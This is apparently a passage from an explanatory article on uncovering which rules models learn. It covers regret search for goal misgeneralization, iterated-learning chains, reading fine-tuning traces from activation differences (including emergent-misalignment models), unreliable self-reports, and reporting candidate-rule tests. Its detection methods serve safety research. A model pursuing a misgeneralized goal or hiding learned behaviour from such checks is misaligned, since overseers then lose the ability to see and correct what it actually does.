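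In the comments, one reader argued that a fairly sophisticated system could already predict how people would label an unusual picture, so the remaining task is getting it to act on that prediction. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't rely on having already learned this. Both points seem right, but for different systems. A current language model can probably list several meanings for the tank photographs if asked, whereas a small image classifier can't.

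For an agent that learns from rewards, the reward can sometimes replace the person. An agent's *regret* is the difference between the most reward it could have earned and what it did earn. If an agent runs past a coin worth 10 points, its regret is 10. Searching for situations with high regret can therefore find places where the agent's goal differs from the intended one, even if nobody has guessed what the agent is pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses regret in training. The method requires no advance knowledge of the mistaken goal or the situations that expose it, but the agent must be able to train in those situations once they are found, and the reward must be reliable there. If the two goals agree in every situation available before deployment, the search cannot reveal that they differ.

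### Chains of learners

Psychologists can study human biases without a list of rules by using *iterated learning*. The first person sees some examples and then answers new questions. Their answers become the second person's examples, and so on down a chain. Each person's bias changes the answers a little, and the changes accumulate.

In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths describes a mathematical result about such chains. It assumes that every learner has the same prior probabilities for the possible rules and updates them by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that each learner then picks a rule at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces data at random as that rule predicts. Under these assumptions, the probability that a learner picks a given rule approaches the rule's prior probability as the chain gets longer, whatever data the first learner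 saw.

The prior is stable because of a simple identity. If the current learner's rule follows the prior, the data d that it produces have overall probability P(d), and the next learner picks rule h with probability

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h),

where the sum covers all possible data.

A small example shows how quickly a chain can get there. Suppose there are two rules, A and B, with prior probabilities of 80% and 20%. Each learner passes on one yes/no answer, which is "yes" 90% of the time under A and 10% of the time under B. A learner who receives "yes" picks A with probability 97%, and one who receives "no" picks it with probability 31%. If the chain starts with somebody who follows B, the chance that a later learner follows A is:

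| Learners after the first | Chance of following A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 9 | 80% |

The method depends on learners picking rules at random. If each learner instead chose the more probable rule, "yes" would always lead to A and "no" would always lead to B. The chain would then spend half its time on each rule, even though the prior favoured A by four to one. The examples also have to be ambiguous. If they always identified the previous learner's rule, every later learner would adopt the first learner's rule, and the chain would reveal nothing about the prior.

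Griffiths reports an experiment with Michael Kalish and Stephan Lewandowsky in which people, arranged in 32 chains of nine, learned how one quantity depended on another. By the end, 28 chains had produced a straight line that sloped upward, and the other four had produced one that sloped downward. Earlier experiments had also found that people favour upward-sloping lines, so the chains seem to have revealed a real preference. The researchers did not have to list the possible functions beforehand.

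The result shows the prior that people bring to this task, which Griffiths says can reflect past experience and memory limits as well as anything innate. Somebody also has to describe the final output, which is easy for a straight line, but a chain of networks might settle on something as hard to describe as a string of 128 bits.

Such a chain would be straightforward to run with neural networks. Each new network, or new copy of a language model, could learn from a few of its predecessor's answers. Whether the chain would recover the network's bias depends on how closely training resembles random choice among the rules that fit. The comparison by Valle Pérez and colleagues is encouraging for small networks trained with many seeds. A language model that always gives its most probable answer is more like the learners who always choose the more probable rule, so its chain could misrepresent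 its bias.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

All these methods infer a rule from a learner's answers, but researchers can also look inside a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared language models before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five positions, they recorded the *activations*, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. They then subtracted one version's activations from the other's and averaged the differences:

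average difference = mean of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before).

They read this difference in two main ways. They inserted it into the model while the model processed a special prompt, and checked which words became likely as the model's next output. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the first method produced words including "Culinary". With the second, the model began writing about a cake-baking method when the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

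To measure how informative these traces were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. The agent had no access to the training data. Another AI model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that it had identified the general subject. The researchers used 33 fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment:

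| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to the models, no traces | 39% | 1% |

The middle row is the most interesting for finding unlisted behaviour, because the agent could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning before anyone had thought of a relevant question.

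These models were unusually easy cases because all their fine-tuning examples had something in common. When the researchers mixed in one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Ordinary training for conversation left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. When they removed the difference from the models' activations, the models predicted the fine-tuning text less accurately, and two of the three tested predicted ordinary text more accurately.

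Knowing the subject of a training set also doesn't show which rule a model learned if the whole set is ambiguous. In the experiment with two written specifications for the same cheese preferences, a trace that indicated "cheese" would not show whether a model valued low prices or American culture. Traces from the documents about each specification might help, but only because those documents were not ambiguous.

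Asking a model what it has learned seems more direct, but untrained self-reports are not very reliable. The stated preferences of the models that assigned ships' crews hardly changed when their choices did. The model trained on insecure code did rate its own alignment poorly, however, which gave the researchers a reason to investigate.

Researchers could try to improve them by fine-tuning many copies of a model to have different known behaviours, and training the copies to describe those behaviours accurately. They would then need to test whether a new copy could describe a behaviour that was not among the training examples, because a copy that succeeds on those examples could have learned to report whatever its trainers believe. The code-labelling example from Friedl and colleagues has the same ambiguity.

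### Reporting an ordinary candidate-rule test

These methods suggest how to make a test with named rules more informative, but none of them replaces it. In an invented experiment, a network learns to sort messages into "urgent" and "not urgent". Every urgent training message mentions a deadline and ends with an exclamation mark, and no other message has either feature. The designer names two candidate rules, one for each feature, and plans to train the network with 100 seeds.

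Before training, the designer records why each rule is on the list. The deadline rule is there because it is the intended one, and the exclamation-mark rule because punctuation is easy for a network to detect. These reasons help readers see what kinds of rule the list probably omits. For example, neither reason would have led anyone to consider message length.

The designer then shows the training set to a few people who have not seen the test or the candidate list, and asks them to write down every rule they think a network might learn. Ideally, they have different backgrounds from the designer's. They name the same two rules and add two more. One is that a message is urgent only if it has both features. The other is that it has fewer than 12 words, because the urgent training messages all happened to be short and the others were all longer. The designer adds test messages that separate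 these rules, and decides that a run follows a rule if it matches at least 95% of the rule's answers. Only then does anyone look at the results:

| Rule | Who named it | Runs that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a deadline | Both | 31 |
| Ends with an exclamation mark | Both | 22 |
| Has both features | Second group | 18 |
| Has fewer than 12 words | Second group | 9 |
| None of these | | 20 |

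With only the original list, 47 runs would have matched neither rule. The second list explains 27 of them, leaving 20 unexplained. The designer should report both the 47 and the 20, because the difference shows how much the first list missed.

It is tempting to use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many rules are still missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. If the first list has n₁ rules, the second has n₂, and they share m, the estimated total is

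n₁ × n₂ / m.

Here the estimate is 2 × 4 / 2 = 4, which suggests that the two groups have found every rule. But 20 runs follow none of the four. The formula assumes that the groups think independently and that every rule is equally easy to think of, and neither assumption is likely to hold. High overlap is therefore a poor reason to stop looking for rules, though low overlap is still a good reason to continue.

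The designer should also report the share of individual answers that match no rule. For questions with many possible answers, this is a simple count. For yes/no questions, an answer can contradict every rule only if the rules all agree, so the test also needs some new messages that are ambiguous in the same way as the training set. As in the tests by Warstadt and colleagues, these messages help separate runs that never learned the task from runs that learned an unlisted rule.

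If many of the 20 unexplained runs give the same answers to the same messages, they may share an unlisted rule, as the third group of bracket-sorting networks did. The designer can examine those answers and propose a fifth rule, but should test it on new messages or new seeds before counting it as a finding.

It is also worth asking a fine-tuned language model varied questions that have nothing to do with the task, and comparing its answers with the original model's. The designer needs about 300 independent answers for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers.

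The results in the table also don't support the general claim that the network "learns to recognise deadlines". The deadline rule is the most common, but only 31% of runs follow it, and with 100 seeds the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.
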